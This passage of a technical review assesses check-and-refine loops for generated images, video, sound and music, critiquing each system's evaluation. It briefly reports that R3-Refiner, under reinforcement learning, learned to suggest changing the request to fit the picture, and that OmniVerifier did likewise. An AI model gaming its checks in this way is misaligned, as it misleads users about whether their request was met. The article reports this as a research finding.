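*CRAFT* (Kovalev, Kuvshinov and colleagues, 2025) runs the whole loop by prompting alone. GPT-5-nano writes the questions, answers them from the picture, gives a short reason for every "no" and revises the prompt. It also checks whether the picture has visible glitches and whether any requested text is readable. CRAFT keeps the picture with the most "yes" answers, even if it isn't the latest one.

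On the 1,060 requests that Cho and colleagues collected, two rounds raised the question-based score from 0.786 to 0.857 for FLUX-Schnell and from 0.87 to 0.91 for FLUX-2 Pro, a stronger generator. The baseline was a single picture from the original prompt, so part of the gain could come from rewriting the prompt or just from a second try.

The scoring is a bigger problem, because GPT-5-nano both chose the picture and graded it, using the same kind of questions. Suppose a judge gives any picture either 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability, regardless of its quality. A single picture then averages 0.80 and the higher-scoring of two averages 0.85, even though the pictures are no better. Some of CRAFT's gains are about as large as this 0.05 difference. Twenty people who work with AI-generated content also tended to prefer CRAFT's pictures, which suggests that some of the improvement is real, but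 they too compared those pictures with single attempts. Kovalev and colleagues also tried GenEval's detectors but considered the results unrepresentative, because the detectors failed even on clear pictures.

The paper calls the extra cost negligible, but that is true only of the checking, which costs about $0.0024 for two rounds. Drawing the image twice roughly doubles its price, from $0.013 to $0.029 for FLUX-Schnell. A user could get two independent attempts for almost the same amount.

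In *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation*, Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026) compared their loop with the best-of-N method, a comparison that CRAFT lacks. They gave both methods the same number of calls to the generator or editor, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash pick the best picture from each. Their loop also works by prompting alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash looks at each picture and decides whether to accept it, edit it, return to the previous version and edit that, or start again.

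This table gives the share of Qwen-Image's pictures that met every requirement on ConceptMix, a test that combines one to seven concepts per request, with 16 calls for each method:

| Concepts | Best of 16 | One loop of 16 | Two loops of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.8% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 74.3% | 87.0% | 87.4% |
| 5 | 60.1% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| 7 | 49.6% | 64.3% | 66.5% |

The advantage was smaller for two commercial generators, at 8.3 points for Google's Nano Banana and 10.6 for GPT-Image with seven concepts.

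A loop can do better on long requests because it doesn't have to get everything right at once. In a hypothetical example, a generator meets each of seven requirements 60% of the time, independently of the others. It then meets all seven in only 2.8% of its pictures, and the chance of getting at least one fully correct picture in 16 is about 37%. If a loop instead starts with one picture and makes 15 edits, each of which fixes one fault 60% of the time and damages nothing, it will almost always meet all seven. Real edits do cause damage, so the real advantage is much smaller.

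The benefit also depends on the kind of requirement. On T2I-CompBench, two loops raised Qwen-Image's score for positions in depth from 63.1 to 76.9 and for numbers from 87.0 to 93.3. The scores for colour and texture, which were already above 92, didn't improve. On TIIF-Bench, a test of detailed instructions, a single loop was no better overall than choosing (85.4 against 85.2), and its score for simple relations fell from 88.3 to 80.5.

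The final judge was a stronger model than the one in the loop, either Gemini 2.5 Pro or an OpenAI model, depending on the test. The T2I-CompBench scores came from OpenAI's model, so a shared preference among Gemini models can't explain those gains. People preferred the loop's pictures in 58.7% of comparisons, a smaller advantage than you might expect from the ConceptMix scores. The budget doesn't count calls to the critic, so the loop used somewhat more computation than the table shows.

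### Loops with trained parts

Two systems from May 2026 train parts of the loop. In *Unlocking Complex Visual Generation via Closed-Loop Verified Reasoning*, Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained both a planner, Qwen3-VL-8B, and a generator, FLUX.2 Klein. The planner looks at the current picture, writes down what is missing and requests the next edit, so the system can build a complicated scene in stages. To produce the training examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran a similar loop while another model checked every step. The researchers discarded any attempt in which the generator failed to carry out a step, and kept the others only if two judges preferred the result to a picture drawn in one go.

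The system, CLVR, raised the smaller generator's score from 0.74 to 0.87 on GenEval and from 0.44 to 0.74 on WISE. Checking doesn't deserve all the credit, because the finished system also uses weights from a faster version of FLUX.2 that scores higher without any loop:

| System | GenEval | WISE |
|---|---|---|
| Faster FLUX.2 alone | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| With prompts rewritten by Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.78 | 0.64 |
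| CLVR | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Rewriting helped on WISE but slightly hurt on GenEval. CLVR beat rewriting on both, so it does more than fill in missing facts. However, the extra training may explain some of the difference, and the main results don't compare CLVR with choosing among several pictures.

The other system, R3-Refiner, comes from *Benchmarking and Evolving Reason-Reflect-Rectify for Reflective Visual Generation* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026). It checks whether a picture matches the request, explains any mismatch and writes an instruction for a separate image editor. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, at first rewarding only correct verdicts. The verdicts improved, but the corrections got worse because the model learned to suggest changing the request to fit the picture. The researchers solved much of this problem by having the editor carry out each instruction and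 adding a reward when the model judged that the new picture matched the original request.

On GenEval++, a harder set of requests, R3-Refiner raised Qwen-Image's accuracy from 65.4% to 71.4% after two rounds, while the best result from choosing among three to six pictures was 68.6%. Judging from the scores, the test appears to have 280 requests, so the gap is about eight pictures. The comparison also favours R3-Refiner, because an untrained Qwen2.5-VL model chose among the candidates. Using the trained model for that choice too would show whether editing improves accuracy beyond the effect of better judgement.

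OmniVerifier-C1, from October 2026, applies the check during the generator's training. It splits a request into yes-or-no questions and uses the share of "yes" answers as the reward. A picture that meets seven of eight requirements scores 0.875, and one that meets two scores 0.25. An all-or-nothing check would give both pictures 0, so the generator couldn't learn that the first is better.

| Generator | Before training, GenEval | All-or-nothing reward | Share of questions |
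|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

After training, each generator draws only one picture per request, so these gains don't come from having more attempts.

The systems differ in how well their tests separate the effect of checking from other explanations:

| System | Training needed | Compared with choosing among as many pictures | Relation of checker and final judge |
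|---|---|---|---|
| PARM++ | Checker and generator | Approximately (20 candidates, with or without up to 3 redraws) | Unrelated: the judge is an object detector |
| CRAFT | None | No | Same model |
| Iterative refinement (Jaiswal) | None | Yes | Same family on some tests, unrelated on others |
| CLVR | Planner and generator | Not in the main results | Unrelated on GenEval |
| R3-Refiner | Checker | Yes, but with an untrained model choosing | Same family (Qwen) |
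| OmniVerifier-C1 | Checker and generator | Not in the main results, but draws only one picture | Unrelated on GenEval |

The relation matters less for R3-Refiner than the table suggests. When Wang and colleagues replaced the Qwen judge with GPT-5.2 on their own benchmark, almost all models, including those from OpenAI and Google, scored slightly lower, and the ranking stayed nearly the same.

### Checkers that miss or invent faults

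Models not trained as checkers make many mistakes on single questions. On 200 questions about generated pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with human annotators 67% of the time before it was trained to become OmniVerifier-C1, and 94% afterward.

Even a small error rate matters when the list of questions is long. With five questions, a checker that answers each one correctly 67% of the time will wrongly find at least one fault in 86% of correct pictures, if its mistakes are independent. At 94% accuracy, the figure is 27% with five questions and 60% with 15. A system that stops only when every answer is "yes" will therefore often keep changing a correct picture.

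The 94% may not hold for other kinds of pictures. On ViVerBench, a broader test of visual checking with 16 kinds of task, the same training raised accuracy only from 65.4% to 68.4%. The human labels could also be more reliable, since three of the paper's authors and two doctoral students each labelled 40 of the 200 questions.

Longer lists also don't always give more accurate scores. The trained checker's overall score differed from the correct one by an average of 0.083 with at most ten questions, 0.039 with 11 to 20, and 0.072 with 21 to 30. Short lists can leave out requirements, and long ones tend to add questions about details the request doesn't mention, such as whether an apple is round.

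Wang and colleagues measured what false alarms do to a loop. They used the same editor each time and counted a picture as correct if it met the whole request:

| Method on GenEval++ | First picture | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the request to the editor again, with no check | 65.4% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Untrained Qwen3-VL-8B as checker | 65.4% | 63.9% | 57.1% |
| R3-Refiner | 65.4% | 70.4% | 71.4% |

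With the untrained checker, the system ended up with about 23 fewer correct pictures out of 280. The researchers attribute this to false alarms, which are also why self-correction can turn right answers into wrong ones in text.

Other untrained checkers improved results, so training isn't always necessary. The untrained checker in the Show-o experiment only chose among finished pictures, so a false alarm could make it pick a worse candidate but couldn't damage a good one. CRAFT and the loop from Jaiswal and colleagues change pictures, but CRAFT keeps the best one so far and the loop can return to an earlier version. Jaiswal and colleagues also used a more capable checker. Anyone building a loop with an untrained checker should at least keep every version and choose among them at the end.

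### Correct instructions that the editor can't carry out

Finding a fault is often easier than fixing it. For their benchmark, R3-Bench, Wang and colleagues collected 670 pictures with requests, of which 448 contained a mismatch. They scored whether a model gave the right verdict and explained the fault correctly. To measure the repair, they had an editor carry out the model's instruction and asked questions about the picture before and after:

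repair score = (share right after − share right before) / (1 − share right before)

If an edit takes a picture from four right answers out of five to all five, the score is 1, because the edit fixed everything that was wrong. If the edit leaves the original fault and makes a second answer wrong, the score is (0.6 − 0.8) / 0.2 = −1.

| Model | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
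| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| R3-Refiner (trained from Qwen3-VL-8B) | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| OmniVerifier (an earlier checker) | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| OmniGen2 (with its own editor) | 0.51 | −0.19 |

All of these models except OmniGen2 used the same editor, so much of the difference in repair comes from the instructions. OmniVerifier diagnosed faults as well as GPT-5.2 did, but it sometimes proposed changing the request. For example, when a picture showed plates instead of bowls, it suggested asking for plates.

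The repair score also depended on which model edited the image. With GPT-5.2 writing the instructions, it was 0.72 for GPT Image, 0.65 for Qwen's editor and 0.55 for Nano Banana.

Wrong counts are especially hard to repair. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.95 for diagnosing whether counts were right but only 0.39 for repairing them. For missing or wrong objects, it scored 0.96 for diagnosis and 0.94 for repair. An image editor can usually add a missing plate, but it struggles to turn seven cups into five, just as generators struggle to draw the right number initially.

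More rounds don't overcome these limits. R3-Refiner's accuracy with Qwen-Image fell from 71.4% after two rounds to 70.0% after three. In some failures, R3-Refiner gave a correct instruction but the editor couldn't add a realistic person. In others, it miscounted crowded scenes with more than ten objects and gave the editor a wrong instruction.

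## Generated video, sound and music

Written plans seem to help with generated video and sound much as they do with still images, by adding details that the request left out, but the evidence is much weaker. Few studies compare a plan with other text of similar length, and many rely on automatic scores that may not match what people see and hear.

A video can have every fault of a still image and others that appear only over time. A ball may hang in the air, or a glass may hit the floor without any effect. Objects may vanish, multiply or change shape between frames. Impossible motion is an error only if the request implies a realistic scene, rather than, say, a cartoon. Generated sound is wrong if it doesn't fit the event or comes at the wrong moment, and generated speech is wrong if it departs from its script. Music is harder to judge, because a request for a sad piano piece rules out a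 trumpet solo but leaves most other musical choices open.

### Rewriting the prompt to correct the physics

Xue, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *PhyT2V*, built a check-and-redraw loop for video that works by prompting alone. For a request such as juice dropping from a bottle onto a counter, it does the following:

1. A language model lists the main objects and describes the physical rules they should follow, for instance that the juice spreads out when it lands.
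2. A captioning model describes the generated clip in words. The language model then reasons step by step about how this caption differs from the request.
3. The language model rewrites the prompt to include the rules and correct the mismatch. It also receives an automatic evaluator's score for the clip, and tries a different approach if the score is below 0.5.

The generator makes a new clip from the new prompt, and the loop repeats until the score is satisfactory or stops improving. The language model doesn't receive the clip itself, so if the caption leaves out that the puddle doesn't grow, the model can't detect the mistake.

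This table gives the share of clips that an automatic evaluator judged physically plausible on two sets of requests:

| Generator and test | Original prompt | One plain rewrite | PhyT2V, one rewrite | PhyT2V, three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-5B, VideoPhy | 26% | 33% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenSora, VideoPhy | 17% | 21% | 29% | 31% |
| CogVideoX-5B, PhyGenBench | 28% | 27% | 32% | 42% |
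| OpenSora, PhyGenBench | 21% | 20% | 25% | 26% |

Comparing PhyT2V with a plain rewrite of the prompt partly controls for the effect of having a better prompt. But a GPT-4 model wrote the plain version, while PhyT2V used the reasoning model o1-preview and had more attempts. Another problem is that the evaluator used to score the videos is also the one Xue and colleagues give as an example of how to guide the loop.

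The paper also overstates its main results. It reports a 2.3-fold improvement in following physical rules, but that figure measures how well the videos matched the request, and it comes from the weakest generator. The largest gain in physics was 2.2-fold. The paper claims an advantage of at least 35% over other rewriters, but the first row of the table shows 27%. Scenes involving heat barely improved in physical plausibility, from 33% to 35% with CogVideoX-5B, and human hands still came out wrong after several rounds.

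Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PhyPrompt*, tested PhyT2V again on 500 requests with the smaller CogVideoX-2B. An automatic evaluator rated each clip from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that scored at least 4:

| Prompt | Matches the request | Physically plausible | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.4% | 55.8% | 32.2% |
| PhyT2V | 45.0% | 62.0% | 36.2% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 47.0% | 60.0% | 37.0% |
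| Rewritten by Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8% | 64.6% | 34.2% |
| Rewritten by PhyPrompt-7B | 47.8% | 66.8% | 40.8% |

PhyT2V's repeated reasoning and checking did no better here than GPT-4o's rewriting. The 0.8-point gap in the last column amounts to four clips.

PhyPrompt-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained first on written reasoning about physics and then with reinforcement learning. The same evaluator produced both the reward and the final scores, so part of PhyPrompt-7B's lead may come from learning what that evaluator scores highly.

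Adding one sentence to a prompt can sometimes make a generated video more physically accurate. When asked for wine being poured into a glass, CogVideoX-5B showed a glass that hardly filled. Adding "The level in the glass rises steadily" to the prompt raised the physics score from 3 to 5. Wu and colleagues conclude that the prompts are at fault rather than the generators, but a third of the clips still fell short on physics with their best prompts.

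*Bootstrapping Physics-Grounded Video Generation through VLM-Guided Iterative Self-Refinement* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also rewrites prompts in a loop without any training, but uses feedback from a vision-language model.

### Drawing the key moments first

A plan can also consist of pictures. In *VChain* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o first predicts what should happen, for example that ice on brown paper in the sun will melt and soak the paper. It then describes the key moments one at a time, and OpenAI's image generator draws each as an edit of the earlier pictures. The system briefly trains a small video generator, Wan2.1, on these pictures (usually three to six), then prompts it with all the descriptions joined together.

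The researchers designed 20 scenarios, and 32 people rated the videos in random order:

| Version | Physics | Cause and effect | Frame quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 32% | 33% | 57% |
| Prompt expanded by GPT | 38% | 42% | 55% |
| Written plan only | 44% | 48% | 64% |
| Key frames, filling in between them | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| Full method | 58% | 62% | 72% |

The percentages are converted from ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, so a score of 58% means an average rating of about 3, not that 58% of the videos obeyed the laws of physics.

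This is the most informative comparison for video, because it separates a better prompt, a written plan and a plan in pictures. Text accounts for about 12 of the 26 points gained on physics, and the pictures and training for the other 14. In one example, a rubber duck sank when the generator had only the written plan and floated when it also had the pictures. But the written plan may have been longer than the expanded prompt, and the pictures came from a much stronger image generator. Raters also preferred the look of the full method's videos, which may have affected how they rated the physics.

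Huang and colleagues note that too much training on still pictures reduces motion in the generated video, and that repeated editing gives later frames a yellow tint.

### Choosing among candidate clips

*Video-T1* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for a good clip without first making a plan. In the simplest version, the generator makes N clips from different random noise, and automatic evaluators pick the best. If each clip has T frames, the generator must produce N × T frames, most of which are discarded.

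A second version, for generators that produce frames in order, drops weak candidates early. It checks the first frame for things like colours, numbers and positions, the middle frames for smooth motion and plausible physics, and the finished clip for how well it matches the request. At each step, the search tries several continuations of every surviving clip and keeps only the best ones. For example, keeping two clips and trying three continuations of each takes six new frames per step, while generating 20 full candidates takes 20.

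Liu and colleagues report that automatic scores rose consistently as the search grew. The generator's prompt stays the same, so better wording can't explain the gains. However, the automatic evaluators may rate the chosen clips more highly than viewers would.

Later work mostly tries to reduce the computation required. *Stream-T1* (2026) searches over short chunks of streaming video, and *Test-Time Scaling for Video Diffusion Models via Diagnosis-Guided Candidate Recycling* (2026) reuses rejected candidates, because a clip with a low score may still contain good motion.

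### Simulating the event first

A language model may correctly predict that a glass breaks when it falls but still get the details of the motion wrong. *PhysLoop* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model build the scene in a physics simulator. The model writes down what should happen, sets up the objects and checks whether the simulated event occurs as planned. A video generator then makes the simulation look realistic, and the language model checks the resulting video. If either check fails, the model revises the stage that caused the problem.

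The simulator provides outside evidence, which the other video methods lack. These are the results on 100 requests, with Seedance 2.5 as the video generator. People rated physics and realism without knowing which system had made each video:

| System | Physics, people | Realism, people | Physics, automatic | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 alone | 3.80 | 4.29 | 21.5 | 73% |
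| PhysLoop with GPT-6 Astra | 4.06 | 3.72 | 15.3 | 85% |
| PhysLoop with Claude Opus 5 | 3.82 | 3.82 | 20.2 | 71% |
| PhysLoop with Kimi K3 | 3.63 | 3.69 | 19.9 | 69% |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulation only | 3.94 | 2.59 | 12.5 | 80% |

PhysLoop clearly improved the videos' physics only with GPT-6 Astra. The physics rating rose by just 0.02 points with Claude Opus 5 and fell with Kimi K3. The videos looked less realistic with all three language models. PhysLoop was much more useful for repairing clips, where it replaces only the faulty part. On 50 repair tasks, 86% of the votes accepted its repair, compared with 19% for Seedance alone. The comparisons don't show how much of the benefit came from having several attempts.

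The automatic physics score moved in the opposite direction from the human one. Across the average scores of the nine systems in the paper, the automatic score correlates at 0.91 with people's ratings of realism but at −0.35 with their ratings of physics. It seems to be higher for videos that look real. Nine averages are a small sample, and the evaluators used for the PhyT2V and PhyPrompt results may work better, but automatic scores alone are weak evidence that a video obeys physical laws.

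The loop's checks are not fully reliable either. Chen and colleagues had three people examine 2,500 videos that the system had accepted for a training set. In 17% of their judgments, the reviewers found that the video broke the physical specification or did not preserve the simulated motion.

### Planning a soundtrack

*ThinkSound* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds sound to silent video. A vision-language model trained for the task processes the clip and writes a plan describing the sounds that should occur and their order. A separate audio generator receives the plan and the video. For a car door that opens and then closes, ThinkSound produced the sounds in the right order, while other systems added an opening sound too early.

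Fifteen people rated the sound's quality and how well it matched the video:

| Version | Distance from real sound | Automatic match with the plan | Quality, people | Match, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 39.8 | 0.41 | 3.91 | 4.04 |
| Coarse plan | 42.7 | 0.34 | – | – |
| Detailed plan | 34.6 | 0.46 | 4.02 | 4.18 |
| Original recordings | – | 0.45 | 4.37 | 4.56 |

A lower distance means the generated sounds resemble real ones more closely as a group. A coarse plan did worse on this measure than no plan, so adding a plan doesn't always help. The detailed plan may also have been longer, and no version received filler text of the same length to test whether length alone made a difference.

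Other differences make the gain hard to interpret. The version without a plan also lacked the text encoder that reads the plan, and Liu and colleagues did not try giving that encoder a plain caption. The automatic match score favours the version with a plan because it compares the sound with the plan's text. The raters saw that text too. Their ratings rose by 0.11 and 0.14 points, a small change given that individual ratings varied by about 0.8. The plan helped more in editing existing sound, where the quality rating rose from 3.53 to 3.92.

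Timing is even harder to assess. The automatic measure of how far the sound is out of sync with the video fell from 0.48 without the plan to 0.46 with it. But the original recordings scored 0.55, worse than either, so the measure can't show that the plan improved timing. The researchers acknowledge that models like their planner often fail to find the exact moment of a sound.

*UALM* (2025) writes a detailed description of the sound before generating it, and can first ask the user for missing details. It reports better control on nuanced requests, but this could come from the more detailed description rather than from reasoning. *AudioChat* (2026) uses structured reasoning to create and edit scenes with several sound sources.

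### Music and speech

A music model can plan a piece without using words. In *Analyzable Chain-of-Musical-Thought Prompting for High-Fidelity Music Generation* (Lam, Xing and colleagues, 2025), the model first produces tokens that represent how the music should sound, and then produces the music itself. Despite the word "prompting" in the title, a user can't make an ordinary music generator do this by changing the prompt.

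Lam and colleagues argue that predicting music one token after another doesn't match how people compose and may make the result less musical. They therefore aim for better music, which won't necessarily follow the request more closely.

*Integrating Text-to-Music Models with Language Models* (2024) uses a written plan. A language model describes the song and its form, then writes a prompt for each part. According to the paper, describing the song first improves its structure, which is more a matter of composition than of accuracy.

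There is little evidence on speech, although it should be the easiest of these outputs to check, since software can transcribe the recording and compare it with the script word by word. None of the results above measure how closely speech matches its script, and one of ThinkSound's main training sets excluded clips with human voices.

### Weaker evidence than for still images

| System | Form of the plan | Control for a longer or better prompt | Judge |
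|---|---|---|---|
| PhyT2V | Text | Plain rewriting by another model | Automatic |
| PhyPrompt | Text | Rewriting by untrained models | Automatic, also used as the reward |
| VChain | Text and pictures | Expanded prompt and written plan, lengths not matched | People |
| Video-T1 | None | Same prompt throughout | Automatic |
| PhysLoop | Text and a simulation | None | People and automatic |
| ThinkSound | Text | Coarse plan, length not matched | People and automatic |

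No one has tested these video and sound systems the way Xu and colleagues tested an image generator, by swapping its planning text for other texts. The experiment by Jaiswal and colleagues, which gave checking and simple selection the same number of attempts, also has no counterpart for video or sound.

The published averages also don't show what happens to individual clips. PhyT2V, for example, doesn't report how many good clips became worse after a rewrite. Vanishing objects, impossible collisions and missing sounds aren't counted separately either, so it isn't clear which of these errors a plan prevents.
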